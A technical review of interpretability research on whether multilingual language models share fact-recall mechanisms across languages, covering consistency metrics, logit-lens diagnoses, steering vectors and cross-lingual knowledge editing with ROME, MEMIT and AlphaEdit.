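The attribution graphs pointed to the same layers for prompts such as "Winter, spring, summer, and autumn are the four". Multilingual groups of features dominated the middle layers, and language-specific ones dominated the last. A few of the late features were active on 50% to 100% of all tokens in their language. When Harrasse and colleagues set these features to zero and activated those of another language, the corresponding word in that language rose sharply in the ranking, but it usually became the top answer only after further adjustments.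 For determiners such as "the", most of the graph was language-specific, so grammar and meaning are not shared equally across languages.

The researchers also trained a model further on Arabic, Chinese or German to see which features changed as it improved. The largest changes were in the last layers. For Arabic, the first layers were also a problem because the tokenizer often split words into small pieces, which the model had to reassemble before it could work with their meaning. Shared features in the middle layers are therefore of limited use for a language if the model has trouble activating them from text in that language or turning their output into words.

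These models have at most about 180 million parameters, though the same pattern of layers also appeared in Llama 3.2 1B. The multilingual score doesn't measure whether a feature carries a particular relation, so a feature for quotation marks would score as highly as one for capital cities.

### Verb agreement in 29 languages

Some languages perform grammatical operations that others lack, so grammar can be used to test when languages share parts of a model. Spanish changes the verb to agree with its subject, from "hablo" (I speak) to "habla" (she speaks), whereas Swedish uses "talar" for both. English changes the verb only in the third person singular, to "speaks". In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) used these differences to study attention heads in six models from five families, including Llama, Gemma and BLOOM. Of their 29 languages, 24 mark agreement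 in the forms tested, four do not, and English does so only partly.

Their prompts named a verb and a pronoun and asked for the present tense. The researchers copied the output of one attention head at a time from a prompt with "she", for example, into the same prompt with "I". Where the two endings differ, let Δ be the score of the ending for "she" minus the score of the ending for "I". The effect of a head is then

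recovery = (Δ patched − Δ unpatched) / (Δ in the "she" prompt − Δ unpatched)

A value of 1 means the head alone fully restores the preference for the correct ending. Repeating this for every head gives a map for each language, and the correlation between two maps measures how much the languages rely on the same heads.

In all the models, languages that mark agreement had clearly similar maps, even when the languages were not closely related. To include languages without agreement in the comparison, Gidi and colleagues measured only how much patching raised the score of the correct form, which also works when the form never changes. By this measure, the maps of two languages with agreement resembled each other much more than either resembled the map of a language without it. The maps of languages without agreement did not resemble each other much.

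The map for English was more similar to those of the languages with agreement when the correct verb form was "speaks" than when it was "speak". This is better evidence than a comparison between languages, because the language and the amount of training text stay the same and only the need for an ending changes.

The evidence that shared heads do the same job in each language is weaker. In languages with agreement, the important heads directed 29% of their attention to the pronoun, compared with 18% in languages without it. Heads that ranked among the top 20 in both of two languages divided their attention between the pronoun, the verb and everything else in similar ways, with an average similarity of about 0.93. But some of that similarity is expected, because most attention goes to "everything else" anyway. Even the average profiles of languages with and without agreement have a cosine similarity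 of 0.98. The main maps also don't show whether a head promotes or suppresses the right form, so two languages could use a head in opposite ways and still look alike.

Unlike agreement, the capital-of relation can be expressed in every language, so it should be a favourable case if models share an operation across the languages that need it. But attention heads are only part of the mechanism. They can combine the subject and the relation in the same way in every language while the feedforward layers, which Gidi and colleagues did not test, supply different facts in different languages.

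## Comparing answers across languages and finding where recall fails

Comparing a model's answers across languages is the easiest test because it requires no access to the model's internals. But every stage of recall affects the answer, so to find out which stage failed, researchers also read the middle layers and try repairs aimed at a single stage.

### Measuring consistency

Suppose a model gives these invented answers about five capitals:

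| Country | English | Spanish | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | Warsaw | Varsovia | Right in both |
| Sweden | Stockholm | Estocolmo | Right in both |
| Turkey | Ankara | Estambul | Right in English only |
| Australia | Sydney | Sídney | Same wrong city |
| Armenia | Tbilisi | Bakú | Different wrong cities |

The model names the same city for three of the five countries, or 60%. Many studies give no credit for shared mistakes such as Sydney. Wang and colleagues, for example, use the overlap of correct answers:

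overlap = facts right in both languages / facts right in at least one of them

Here the overlap is 2/3, or 67%. Dividing by all five facts would give 40%. Published figures use both denominators, so it matters which one a study chose. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on KLAR in 17 languages. On average across language pairs, Gemma 3 12B got 64% of all facts right in both languages, but the overlap was 78%.

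The overlap is the same in both directions, so it doesn't show which language is weaker. *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* (Lim, Aji and Cohn, 2025) therefore calculates a separate ratio for each direction. In the example, two of the three facts that are right in English are also right in Spanish, and no others are, so the ratio is 2/3 starting from English and 2/2 starting from Spanish. It also calculates these ratios for mistakes. One of the two wrong English answers, Sydney, recurs in Spanish.

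Qi, Fernández and Bisazza (2023), in *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, wanted a measure that does not depend on accuracy. Their RankC compares how the model ranks a list of candidate answers in two languages. For one question with N candidates,

score = Σ w(j) · o(j), summed over j = 1 to N, with w(j) = e^(N−j) / Σ e^(N−k)

Here o(j) is the share of the top j candidates that the two rankings have in common, and the weights w(j) make the top of the ranking count most. With three candidates, the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Suppose the model ranks the candidates for Turkey as Ankara, Istanbul and Izmir in English, but puts Istanbul before Ankara in Spanish. The top candidates differ, so o(1) is 0. The top two and top three contain the same cities in both languages, so o(2) and o(3) are 1, and the score is 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33.

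RankC scores are hard to compare between datasets because the score for unrelated rankings depends on the number of candidates. With four candidates, the formula gives unrelated rankings an average of 0.38. Wang and colleagues avoid RankC because it relies on the first token of each answer.

A model that answers with some randomness can also differ between languages in how often it gives each answer. The Jensen–Shannon distance measures this. If P and Q are the shares of each answer in the two languages and M is their average,

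distance = √( ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M) )

The distance is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the languages have no answer in common. Suppose the model answers a question about Turkey ten times in each language. In English it says Ankara nine times and Istanbul once, and in Spanish it says Ankara six times and Istanbul four times. The distance is 0.30, although Ankara is the most common answer in both. Small samples inflate the distance. If the model says Ankara nine times in one set and seven times in another, the distance is 0.22, and two sets of answers in the same language could easily differ that much.

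### How consistent current models are

The table below gives Liu and colleagues' results for the largest model they tested in each of four families. The last column shows roughly what the overlap would be if success in one language were unrelated to success in another, which is p / (2 − p) when accuracy is p in both languages.

| Model | Accuracy | Overlap | Overlap if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
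| Gemma 3 12B | 73% | 78% | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71% | 74% | 55% |
| Qwen3 8B | 65% | 67% | 48% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 43% | 39% | 27% |

All four overlaps are well above the unrelated level. The lowest is for OLMo, which was trained mostly on English. The languages could overlap this much without shared storage. The capital of France appears often in every language's texts and the capital of a former state appears rarely in any, so separate stores would tend to contain the same facts.

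The share of facts a model gets right falls sharply when it must answer correctly in every language. On the multiple-choice questions of PolyFact, von Rad and colleagues found that Qwen-2.5 7B scored 54% in nine widely used languages and 42% in Indonesian, Bengali and Swahili, but answered only 5.3% of the facts correctly in all 12. OLMo-2 7B did so for 1.7%. The models' RankC scores are much higher, at 62% for Qwen and 57% for OLMo, but unrelated rankings of four options would score 38%.

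*Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (Manev, July 2026) reports a baseline for four models from 2025: Gemma 3 12B, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen 3 30B-A3B and Llama 4 Maverick. Manev asked each question ten times at each of two levels of randomness, in English, German, Spanish, Bulgarian, Swedish and Korean. GPT-5.1 then converted the answers into a standard English form. The average distance between answers in two languages ranged from 0.13 for Spanish and Swedish to 0.28 for Bulgarian and Korean.

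The distance varied even more by relation, averaging 0.13 for capitals, 0.36 for religion, 0.40 for city of origin and 0.41 for occupation. Manev deliberately included facts with several valid answers, such as the citizenship of the chess player Boris Spassky, so a large distance does not mean that the model was wrong. Some of the distance may also be sampling noise. The pattern held at both levels of randomness, but comparing two sets of answers in the same language would show how much noise to subtract.

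The models in these studies are much weaker than the best ones of late 2026, which may well be more consistent. In the older models Qi and colleagues tested, size made no visible difference to RankC. Consistency was higher between related languages, and even more so between languages with overlapping vocabularies. The researchers suggested that facts may spread between languages mainly through shared words and less through deeper shared representations.

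Ai, Ihsani and Kan (2025), in *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?*, found evidence against a simple version of this view. They compared XLM-R with XLM-V, a similar model whose vocabulary has about 900,000 tokens instead of 250,000, so its languages share fewer word pieces. XLM-V was slightly more consistent, and its consistency rose in the last layers, where XLM-R's dropped. Shared spelling therefore helps, but a model can reach consistent answers without it.

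### Where the right answer gets lost

To find the stage at which recall fails, researchers use the logit lens on prompts that the model answers wrongly:

1. Run the model on the prompt, for example a Chinese question about Canada's capital.
2. At each layer, read the rank of the right answer in English ("Ottawa"), of the right answer in Chinese (渥太华), and of the wrong answer the model eventually gives, such as 多伦多 (Toronto).
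3. If "Ottawa" reaches the top in the middle layers but 渥太华 never does, the error probably arose at the language transition.
4. If neither form of the right answer rises, recall failed earlier.

Wang and colleagues applied this to Llama 2 7B and BLOOM 560M. They looked at facts that a model got right in English but wrong in another language. On average, both forms of the right answer rose in the ranking in the middle layers, much as they do when the model succeeds, and the wrong answer overtook them only in the last layers. In individual examples from Llama 2, such as the question about Canada, the right English answer was often the top token before the model produced the wrong city. The researchers concluded that recall fails mainly at the language transition.

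The average curves, however, include the right answer in both languages but the wrong answer only in the language of the prompt. They therefore cannot rule out that English "Toronto" was rising alongside "Ottawa", which would mean the model was already undecided between the two cities before the transition. The individual examples rule this out where "Ottawa" came first, but the paper does not count how many errors follow that pattern.

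Lu and colleagues did count, and got a very different result. They tested Llama 3.2 3B on 2,385 prompts in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish, and it answered 1,877 of them incorrectly. In 21.7% of these errors, the top token at layer 21 of 28 was the right answer in English.

Lu and colleagues say that the English answer was missing in the second group, but this depends on the layer. The percentages below follow from the counts they give for each layer:

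| Layer | Wrong answers with the English answer on top | Right answers with the English answer on top |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12% | 55% |
| 21 | 22% | 76% |
| 25 | 25% | 70% |
| 26 | 51% | 55% |

The share of errors hardly changes from layer 21 to layer 25, so the 21.7% figure does not depend on the choice of layer within that range. The jump at layer 26 is harder to interpret, because the model may find some answers late, or the lenient scoring, which accepts fragments of the right answer, may produce more false matches near the output. At layer 21, about a quarter of the right answers had no English answer on top (last column), so either the model can do without this stage or the lens misses it.

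For the larger group of errors, Lu and colleagues examined an earlier stage of the process. At the last token of an English prompt, the lens tends to show the relation before the answer, such as "religion" before "Buddhism" for a prompt about Thailand. Across all prompts, not only those answered wrongly, the relation word was the top token at layer 16 for 43.30% of the English prompts and 32.65% of the others. The gap suggests that non-English prompts trigger recall less reliably. But the relation word was not the top token for more than half of the English prompts either, and the count accepts only English words, which may understate the rate for other languages.

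A test on attention heads supports the same diagnosis more directly. For each relation, Lu and colleagues found the five heads that mattered most for right answers in English and switched them off. Accuracy dropped considerably on non-English prompts that the model had answered correctly. On those it had answered wrongly, switching off the heads had little effect on the scores of either the right answer or the one it gave. The model therefore uses some of the same heads as in English when it answers correctly in other languages, but not when it fails.

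### Why the two diagnoses differ

The studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they examine different errors. Wang and colleagues considered only facts that the model gets right in English, which it must therefore have stored. Lu and colleagues included every wrong answer, even for facts that the model may not know in any language. If the model hasn't stored a fact, the right answer can't appear in its middle layers, so including such cases raises the share of early failures.

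The prompts also differ. Llama 2 answered 71% of the KLAR questions correctly, while Llama 3.2 3B correctly completed only 21% of the prompts by Lu and colleagues, which were bare sentence openings, some of them faulty. For these prompts, the lens sometimes showed a meaningless top token such as "WHAT". Putting five example facts in the same language before each prompt raised accuracy considerably, so the model had often failed to identify the task. When a model makes fewer errors of this kind, a larger share of its remaining errors can come from the last step.

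Finally, the two groups define success in the middle layers differently. Wang and colleagues track the average rank of the right answer, while Lu and colleagues require it to rank first. An answer that climbs from rank 10,000 to rank 5 therefore looks like successful recall in the first study and failed recall in the second.

Applying both measures to the same set of one model's errors, limited to facts it can recall in English, would show how much real disagreement remains. For now, the results are compatible with both kinds of failure being common, in proportions that depend on the model and the prompt.

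### Repairs that target the output

Improving how the model converts its answer into another language can test whether many errors arise at that step. If they do, the improvement should correct them, but it should do little for English prompts in a model whose middle layers already favour English.

Wang and colleagues replaced the last layers with a linear map, built like a linear relational map and with the same scaling factor β. The map starts from the last-token vector at layer 30 of 32 in Llama 2 and layer 21 of 24 in BLOOM. The researchers fitted one map for each language, using 25 correctly answered facts per relation. This raised Llama 2's average accuracy over 12 languages, including English, from 71.47% to 76.08%, and BLOOM's over seven languages from 43.24% to 51.67%. The overlap between languages also rose, by about five points in Llama 2 and six in BLOOM.

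This is weak evidence about the language transition because English improved too. In Llama 2, English gained 3.7 points and the other languages gained an average of 4.7. In BLOOM, English gained 11.4 points and the others averaged 7.9. Most of the benefit must therefore come from something that also helps when the answer is in English. The shortcut also starts two layers after the transition begins by Wang and colleagues' account, so it does not bypass the whole transition. They also chose β separately for each language to maximise accuracy, and scored the shortcut on all of KLAR, including the facts they used to fit it.

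Lu and colleagues tested the output stage with a vector instead. They first asked Llama 3.2 3B to translate the answer words explicitly, which it did correctly 56.1% of the time. Both translation and recall rely on the feedforward updates of layers 22 to 27, but the neuron activity in the two tasks had an average cosine similarity of only 0.5. The researchers concluded that the model has a better way of translating than the one it uses during recall. To activate it, they calculated

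v = mean last-token vector of translation prompts − mean last-token vector of recall prompts

and added v at layer 21 of the recall prompts. Among test prompts for which the middle layers showed the right English answer, the share with a right final answer rose from 39.56% to 67.74%. Chinese, Japanese and Korean gained the most. French and Spanish had fewer conversion errors to begin with.

This is better evidence than the shortcut for a separate output stage, because v comes from translation and contains no particular answer. However, adding v also increased the number of prompts for which the lens showed the right English answer, so v seems to also clear up some confusion before the conversion. The two percentages may therefore cover somewhat different groups of prompts.

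### Repairs that target the request and the subject

To address the earlier failures, Lu and colleagues built a recall vector. They gave the model five-example prompts and averaged the last-token vectors over all ten relations and all languages. They then added twice this average at the model's layer 3 when it processed prompts without examples. The relation word appeared more often, the English answer followed more often, and the attention heads that matter for English recall became active. Together, the two vectors raised accuracy by an average of 19 points, and by 37.6 points in the language where the model had done worst.

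A vector averaged over ten relations probably signals only that the prompt calls for a fact, not how to find a currency in particular. So where the vector corrected an answer in Korean, the model already had the fact and a way to retrieve it, but the Korean prompt had failed to trigger the retrieval. Five actual examples worked even better, which is unsurprising because they also show the specific relation and the output language.

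Failures can also begin with the subject. Liu and colleagues had their 12 models translate the subjects and objects of the KLAR facts between every pair of languages. The better a model translated subjects between two languages, the more its correct answers in those languages overlapped, with a correlation above 0.7 in every model. For objects, the correlation was above 0.5. A model does better at both tasks in languages it has seen more of, so the correlations alone do not show that one ability depends on the other.

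The researchers also report that almost all consistent facts are "aligned", but they count a fact as aligned if the model correctly translates either the subject or the object in at least one direction. By that standard, Llama 3.1 8B aligned 99% of all facts, so we would expect nearly all of its consistent facts to be aligned too. Yet it answered only 60% of the facts correctly in both languages, so recognising the names is not enough to recall a fact in both.

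In a more informative experiment, they added the subject's English name to the prompt in brackets, so that a Japanese question about France's capital contained both "フランス" and "France" but was otherwise in Japanese. Accuracy rose from 71% to 76% in Llama 3.1 8B, from 73% to 76% in Gemma 3 12B and from 43% to 56% in the English-centred OLMo 2 13B. Replacing the Japanese name with the English one helped less, and in the smallest OLMo model it made the answers less consistent.

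Adding the English name removed between about a tenth and a quarter of the errors in these three models. In those cases, the Japanese words for "capital" were good enough and the model could express the answer in Japanese; only the link from the Japanese name to the fact was too weak. The English name might also activate English-based recall more generally, so some of the gain could have come from a stronger request.

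Ai and colleagues kept the sentence in English and changed only the subject's name, using 52 other languages. The models' predictions often changed, especially when the name was in a different script. The relation's wording and the output language stayed the same, so neither can explain the change. Predictions could differ even when the internal vectors for the two versions were similar.

### Training and steering for consistency

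Von Rad and colleagues tried to improve consistency by training OLMo-2 7B and Qwen-2.5 7B on PolyFact. One method, reinforcement learning, had the model answer each question in all 12 languages, eight times. The model earned a point for each right answer, lost half a point for an answer that was not among the options, and earned an extra point if all 12 answers were right. The researchers compared this method with ordinary fine-tuning on the right answers and with DCO, which makes the model's probabilities for the options more alike across languages.

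The table shows changes in percentage points. The last two columns are for KLAR, where the model has to produce the answer itself:

| Model and training | PolyFact RankC | KLAR, trained languages | KLAR, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, ordinary fine-tuning | −0.6 | +1.3 | −0.3 |
| OLMo, DCO | +5.9 | +6.3 | +4.0 |
| OLMo, reinforcement learning | −0.1 | +8.4 | +5.9 |
| Qwen, ordinary fine-tuning | +3.3 | +2.8 | +4.1 |
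| Qwen, DCO | +5.9 | −0.6 | +0.1 |
| Qwen, reinforcement learning | +1.6 | +9.4 | +8.2 |

In Qwen, DCO produced the largest gain in consistency but no real gain in recall. In OLMo, reinforcement learning improved recall considerably while RankC stayed flat. Consistency measured by ranking options is therefore a poor indicator of whether a model can recall facts in several languages.

Because the researchers removed overlapping facts from KLAR, the gains suggest that training made existing knowledge easier to reach. But most of OLMo's improvement from reinforcement learning came from eliminating incoherent answers, such as random numbers or mixtures of languages, which are little evidence about relations. Among the other errors, right answers in English were more common for languages in the Latin script, while wrong answers in the right language were more common for languages such as Chinese.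 A single score counts both as failures, although only the first clearly points to a problem at the output stage.

Manev tested whether an English prompt could produce the answers typical of another language. For Gemma 3 12B, he selected questions on which the English answers differed from the German, Spanish or Bulgarian ones. In one version of the test, an instruction in English to answer as a typical person from Bulgaria reduced the distance to the Bulgarian answers from 0.58 to 0.49. Adding a steering vector to the residual stream instead reduced it to 0.50. For German, the distance fell from 0.52 to 0.40 with the instruction and to 0.44 with the vector.

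The instruction contains no Bulgarian words, so the model must also be able to reach some of the answers it favours under Bulgarian prompts from English. Manev infers that inconsistency depends partly on which answer the model selects. This applies most clearly to questions with several valid answers, where selecting a different one isn't a failure of recall. In one Bulgarian setting, steering worsened the results for 182 ordinary subjects, which had needed no correction, and improved them for only 36, whereas the instruction changed ordinary facts very little.

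### What differing answers say about a shared relation

A wrong answer in Spanish can arise at several stages, and only some of them involve the relation. To separate them, a researcher can combine the readings and repairs:

| What fails | What one would expect to see | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising the subject | The model cannot translate "Polonia" | Adding "Poland" to the prompt |
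| Recognising the request | The relation does not surface at the last token | Examples, or a request copied from a prompt about another country |
| Finding the fact | The model recognises the subject and the request, but no form of the answer rises | Supplying the fact |
| Producing the word | "Warsaw" rises, but "Varsovia" does not | The translation vector |

A model with one capital-of operation for all languages could fail in any of these ways, so disagreement between its answers in different languages does not refute a shared relation. For some errors, the results of Lu and colleagues even suggest that the relation is shared, since a general signal was enough to make the model process failing prompts with the attention heads it uses for English.

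A separate, weaker Spanish operation would be hardest to distinguish from missing facts because both would appear in the third row, but the pattern of errors across countries could help. Missing facts should cause errors for individual countries, especially those that Spanish texts seldom mention. A weak operation should impair recall of capitals in general, even for well-known countries, while the model still correctly answers questions about the same countries' currencies.

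Agreement between languages is just as ambiguous. BLOOM 560M named the right instrument for only 46% of the musicians in KLAR, yet the overlap between languages was 98%. A model that answered "piano" for everyone would produce the same pattern, because it would be right about the same pianists in every language.

Shared mistakes are somewhat better evidence than shared right answers, because right answers can match simply by being correct. Lim and colleagues gave Qwen 2.5 3B translated multiple-choice questions on general knowledge and found that 44% of its wrong answers in one language recurred in another. About 17% would have recurred if the errors had fallen on the options at random. But two separate models, one trained on English and one on Spanish, could also share some mistakes. For example, both could choose Sydney as Australia's capital because it is more famous than Canberra in texts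 in both languages.

Lim and colleagues also found signs that larger models rely less on a shared space. In the middle layers of the smaller Gemma 2 models, the English versions of the answer options were more probable. In the 27-billion-parameter model, the versions in the prompt's language were more probable from layer 22 on, yet this model was more accurate. Pushing the middle layers towards English improved accuracy and consistency with English mainly in small models. The logit lens cannot show whether the larger model uses separate operations. By contrast, Lindsey and colleagues compared two Claude models and found more shared features in the larger one.

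Lim and colleagues interpret their results as support for an earlier finding in *Beneath the Surface of Consistency* (Ifergan, Choshen and colleagues, 2024) that models can store and process information separately for different languages. A large model could then give the same answers in English and Spanish because it has learned most facts separately in each language. The overlap Liu and colleagues measured rose from 51% in Gemma 3 1B to 78% in Gemma 3 12B. That increase could come from more sharing between languages or from the larger model learning more facts separately in each one.

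## Editing a fact in one language and testing it in others

If a model uses the same stored association between Poland and Warsaw in English and Spanish, changing that association should change its answer in both languages. Matching answers in an unedited model are not enough to show that the association is shared, so researchers edit the model's weights using only English, for example to make it name Stockholm as Poland's capital. They then ask for the capital in Spanish. If the model answers "Estocolmo", the edit has transferred.

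The prediction assumes that the languages share a store and that the edit changes this store. If an edit fails to transfer, either assumption could be wrong.

### How an edit rewrites a fact

Most studies use locate-then-edit methods, which choose layers where a model seems to recall facts and calculate a change to their weights. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced the best-known of these, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. ROME targets the middle-layer feedforward updates at the subject's last token, which they had identified through causal tracing on GPT-2 XL. In that tracing, restoring these updates raised the probability of the right answer by up to 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.6 points for attention updates at the same token.

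ROME treats the second half of a feedforward layer as a memory that looks up values by their keys. The layer first computes a list of neuron activations, the key k, and then multiplies it by a weight matrix W to produce its update, the value v:

v = W k

The key identifies the subject, and the value contains what the layer adds about it. To make Stockholm the capital of Poland:

1. Put short random texts before "Poland", run the model on them, and average the neuron activations at the last token of "Poland". This gives k.
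2. Search for a value v* that makes the model complete "The capital of Poland is" with "Stockholm". A penalty discourages values that also change how the model completes "Poland is a".
3. Calculate the correction r = v* − W k, which is what the layer's present output lacks.
4. Change the weights: W_new = W + r (C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k).

Multiplying W_new by k gives W k + r, which equals v*. The matrix C, estimated from Wikipedia text, measures how large ordinary keys tend to be in each direction. Its inverse shifts the change towards directions in which other keys are usually small, so that the edit disturbs few other facts.

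MEMIT extends ROME to many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. If the columns of K and R are the keys and corrections for all the facts, the change to one layer is

ΔW = R Kᵀ (λC + K Kᵀ)⁻¹

where λ sets how strongly the method protects existing knowledge. AlphaEdit goes further and removes any part of the change that would act on directions that existing keys use heavily.

In ROME, the key depends only on the subject. The relation enters in step 2, through the prompt used to find v*. The edit therefore attaches a new attribute to "Poland" but does not change the mechanism that reads out a country's capital.

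### An English edit in five languages

The most detailed study of edit transfer is *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* by Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (November 2026). They edited facts in English and tested the edits in English, German, Hindi, Urdu and Chinese. They took the edits from a translated version of CounterFact, a set of false statements that Meng and colleagues compiled for testing edits.

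The efficacy score is the share of facts for which the new answer is more probable than the old one after the edit. This is a lenient measure. If the new answer, "Estocolmo", has a probability of 2%, the old answer, "Varsovia", has 1% and "Madrid" has 30%, the edit counts as a success even though the model would answer "Madrid".

The score also needs to be compared with its value before the edit. In English, the model usually prefers the true answer before the edit, so a high score means that the edit worked. In a language where the model doesn't know the fact, the new answer may already be more probable about half the time. Verma and colleagues avoid this problem by also reporting how much the edit changed the log of the ratio of the new answer's probability to the old answer's. The table shows both measures for AlphaEdit in Llama 3.1 8B. The factors, calculated from the reported averages,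 show how many times larger this ratio became.

| Test language | Efficacy after an English edit | Factor after an English edit | Factor after an edit in the test language |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 96.99% | About 2,600 | About 2,600 |
| German | 89.61% | About 100 | About 8 |
| Hindi | 58.74% | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| Urdu | 54.08% | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Chinese | 57.86% | 1.2 | 3.3 |

Based on the factors, the edits seem to have barely changed the answers in Hindi, Urdu and Chinese. Efficacy was above 50% in these languages, but most of the successes seem to be facts for which the model already preferred the new answer before the edit.

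The last column shows that edits made directly in Hindi, Urdu or Chinese were weak too. Verma and colleagues chose which layers to edit by testing English edits, and those layers may suit other languages less well. In German, the English edit worked better than the German one. Some of the failure in the more distant languages therefore comes from the editing method, and only the difference between the last two columns can count as a failure to transfer.

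The other two methods provide even less evidence. ROME's efficacy was only 50.78% in English itself, with 72.62% in German and 33.59% in Chinese, and MEMIT's was 5.15% in English. When an edit fails in its own language, its failure in other languages is weak evidence about what the languages share.

AlphaEdit gave different results in Gemma 3 4B. English edits raised the log ratio more than edits made in the tested language did, by 8.6 versus 5.7 in Hindi and 6.1 versus 4.3 in Chinese. The apparent transfer is strong, but on zsRE, a second set of facts, the same method had no useful effect in English, where the log ratio fell by 0.07. The edits were also in layers 28 to 32 of 34, and changes that late could shift the probabilities of many answers at once. The Gemma results are too unstable to settle how well edits transfer, but they show that transfer to distant languages is not weak in every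 model and setting.

### Splitting the gap into two parts

To explain why transfer fails, Verma and colleagues compared what an English edit delivers in another language with what an edit in that language would have delivered. Let k₁ and r₁ be the key and the correction for the English edit, and k₂ and r₂ those for a Chinese edit of the same fact. When the model reads the Chinese name, it multiplies the edited weights by k₂:

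W_new k₂ = W k₂ + α r₁, where α = (k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₂) / (k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₁)

The number α says how much of the English correction gets through. It is 1 if the two keys are identical and 0 if the edit has no effect on the Chinese key. Since a Chinese edit would have added r₂, the gap between the two is

g = r₂ − α r₁

Next, split r₂ into a part along r₁ and a part at right angles to it: r₂ = γ r₁ + r⊥. Substituting gives g = (γ − α) r₁ + r⊥. The two terms are at right angles, so by Pythagoras' theorem

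|g|² / |r₁|² = (γ − α)² + |r⊥|² / |r₁|²

The first term is a mismatch in strength, and the second is a mismatch in direction. An English edit can only add multiples of r₁, so it cannot remove the second term.

For ROME edits from English to Chinese at layer 20 of Llama 3.1 8B, the averages were α = 0.086, γ = 0.297 and |r⊥|/|r₁| = 0.966. The squared gap is then

(0.297 − 0.086)² + 0.966² = 0.045 + 0.933 ≈ 0.98

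This calculation is only illustrative, because it squares averages instead of averaging the squares for each fact. Still, the edit achieves little by this measure. With no edit, α would be 0 and the squared gap would be 1.02. The best possible value of α would lower the squared gap only to 0.93.

Verma and colleagues then tried to bring the keys closer together before editing. They trained layers 16 to 25 so that the neuron activations for a subject in one language resembled those for the same subject in another, and differed from those for other subjects. This raised α for Chinese from 0.086 to 0.579, while γ (0.302) and the orthogonal part (0.960) hardly changed. The squared gap is now

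(0.302 − 0.579)² + 0.960² = 0.077 + 0.922 ≈ 1.00

So the Chinese key matches the English one far better, but the gap is slightly larger. Verma and colleagues conclude that matching keys are necessary for transfer but not sufficient, because the two languages need corrections in different directions.

Their own results raise doubts about whether the gap measures what matters for transfer. The same calculation for all four languages gives:

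| Test language | α before and after training | Squared gap before and after | ROME efficacy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.212 → 0.858 | 0.90 → 0.88 | 72.62% → 61.17% |
| Hindi | 0.025 → 0.618 | 0.85 → 1.03 | 49.61% → 50.19% |
| Urdu | 0.015 → 0.517 | 0.81 → 0.97 | 46.70% → 59.22% |
| Chinese | 0.086 → 0.579 | 0.98 → 1.00 | 33.59% → 39.51% |

In all four languages, efficacy and the gap moved in the same direction after training, the opposite of what we'd expect if a smaller gap meant better transfer. The training also lowered the model's accuracy on a multilingual reasoning test by 4 to 8 points, so these comparisons don't isolate the gap's effect. But even before this training, a larger gap correlated only weakly with a larger advantage for edits made in the test language, with rank correlations between 0.11 and 0.22.

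One possible reason is that the gap measures the distance to one particular solution, the one that a Chinese edit happens to find, and other solutions may work as well. Suppose the Chinese and English keys were identical, so that α was 1 and the English correction reached the Chinese prompt in full. With the original Chinese values, the squared gap would be (0.297 − 1)² + 0.933 ≈ 1.43, larger than with no edit. But a correction that makes the model say "Stockholm" in English might still work in Chinese if later layers translate it.

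### Why similar names can have a low α

A low α is also weaker evidence of separate representations than it seems. Because of the factor C⁻¹, α gives little weight to directions that many keys share. If what "Poland" and its Chinese name have in common lies in such directions, the edit will have little effect on it, and α can be low despite the overlap.

An example with invented numbers makes this concrete. Let each key have three numbers, the first for what the languages share and the other two for English and Chinese:

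- English key: (3, 1, 0)
- Chinese key: (3, 0, 1)

The cosine similarity of the two keys is 9/10 = 0.9. Now suppose that ordinary text uses the shared direction 90 times as heavily as the other two, so that C⁻¹ multiplies it by 1/90. Then

α = (9/90) / (9/90 + 1) = 0.1 / 1.1 ≈ 0.09

Only 9% of the correction would reach the Chinese name, even though the keys are nearly the same. A method that protects other facts may therefore write its change into whatever is specific to the English name. One could check whether this happens in real models by reporting the plain cosine similarity of the keys next to α.

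### The same comparison within English

ROME searches for a separate value for every prompt, so the values could differ even between prompts in the same language. A fair test of the orthogonal part therefore needs a comparison within one language. Verma and colleagues made this comparison for 21 facts, using an English paraphrase, an English sentence with the relation reversed ("Warsaw is the capital of…" instead of "The capital of Poland is"), and the four translations. The last column below shows the cosine similarity between the two corrections, calculated from the reported averages.

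| Second version of the fact | γ | Orthogonal part | Approximate cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| English paraphrase | 0.556 | 0.718 | 0.61 |
| English, relation reversed | 0.522 | 0.829 | 0.53 |
| German | 0.591 | 0.826 | 0.58 |
| Chinese | 0.400 | 1.031 | 0.36 |
| Hindi | 0.229 | 0.941 | 0.24 |
| Urdu | 0.190 | 0.920 | 0.20 |

Most of the orthogonal part also appears when the second version is an English paraphrase. Using German adds about as much to it as reversing the relation in English does, so these figures are not evidence that the model stores the fact separately for German. Hindi, Urdu and Chinese differ from English by more than a paraphrase does, with an average increase of 0.246, and that increase is the part that language could explain.

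A large gap is compatible with successful transfer. The two English sentences have the same subject, so ROME's key is the same for both and α is 1. The squared gap for the paraphrase is then (0.556 − 1)² + 0.718² ≈ 0.71, not far below the 0.98 for Chinese. Yet Meng and colleagues found that ROME edits in GPT-2 XL generalise well to paraphrases.

Verma and colleagues tried to predict the correction for another language from the English one, and explained at most 3.6% of its variance at layer 20. They also chose the best of seven layers separately for each of 82 facts, which lowered the orthogonal part only to between 0.77 and 0.80. Both results rule out simple remedies for failed edits, but to draw conclusions about languages, we would again need the same figures for English paraphrases. Running the search twice on one English prompt, with different random texts in front of the subject, would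 be an even stricter control.

The difference between languages may also come partly from the token each search targets. The English value has to make the model produce the token "Stockholm", and the Chinese value the first token of 斯德哥尔摩. At layer 20 of 32, the search can meet this requirement by finding a value that points towards a particular word instead of the concept STOCKHOLM. The two corrections could then lie in different directions even if both languages read the capital from one shared store.

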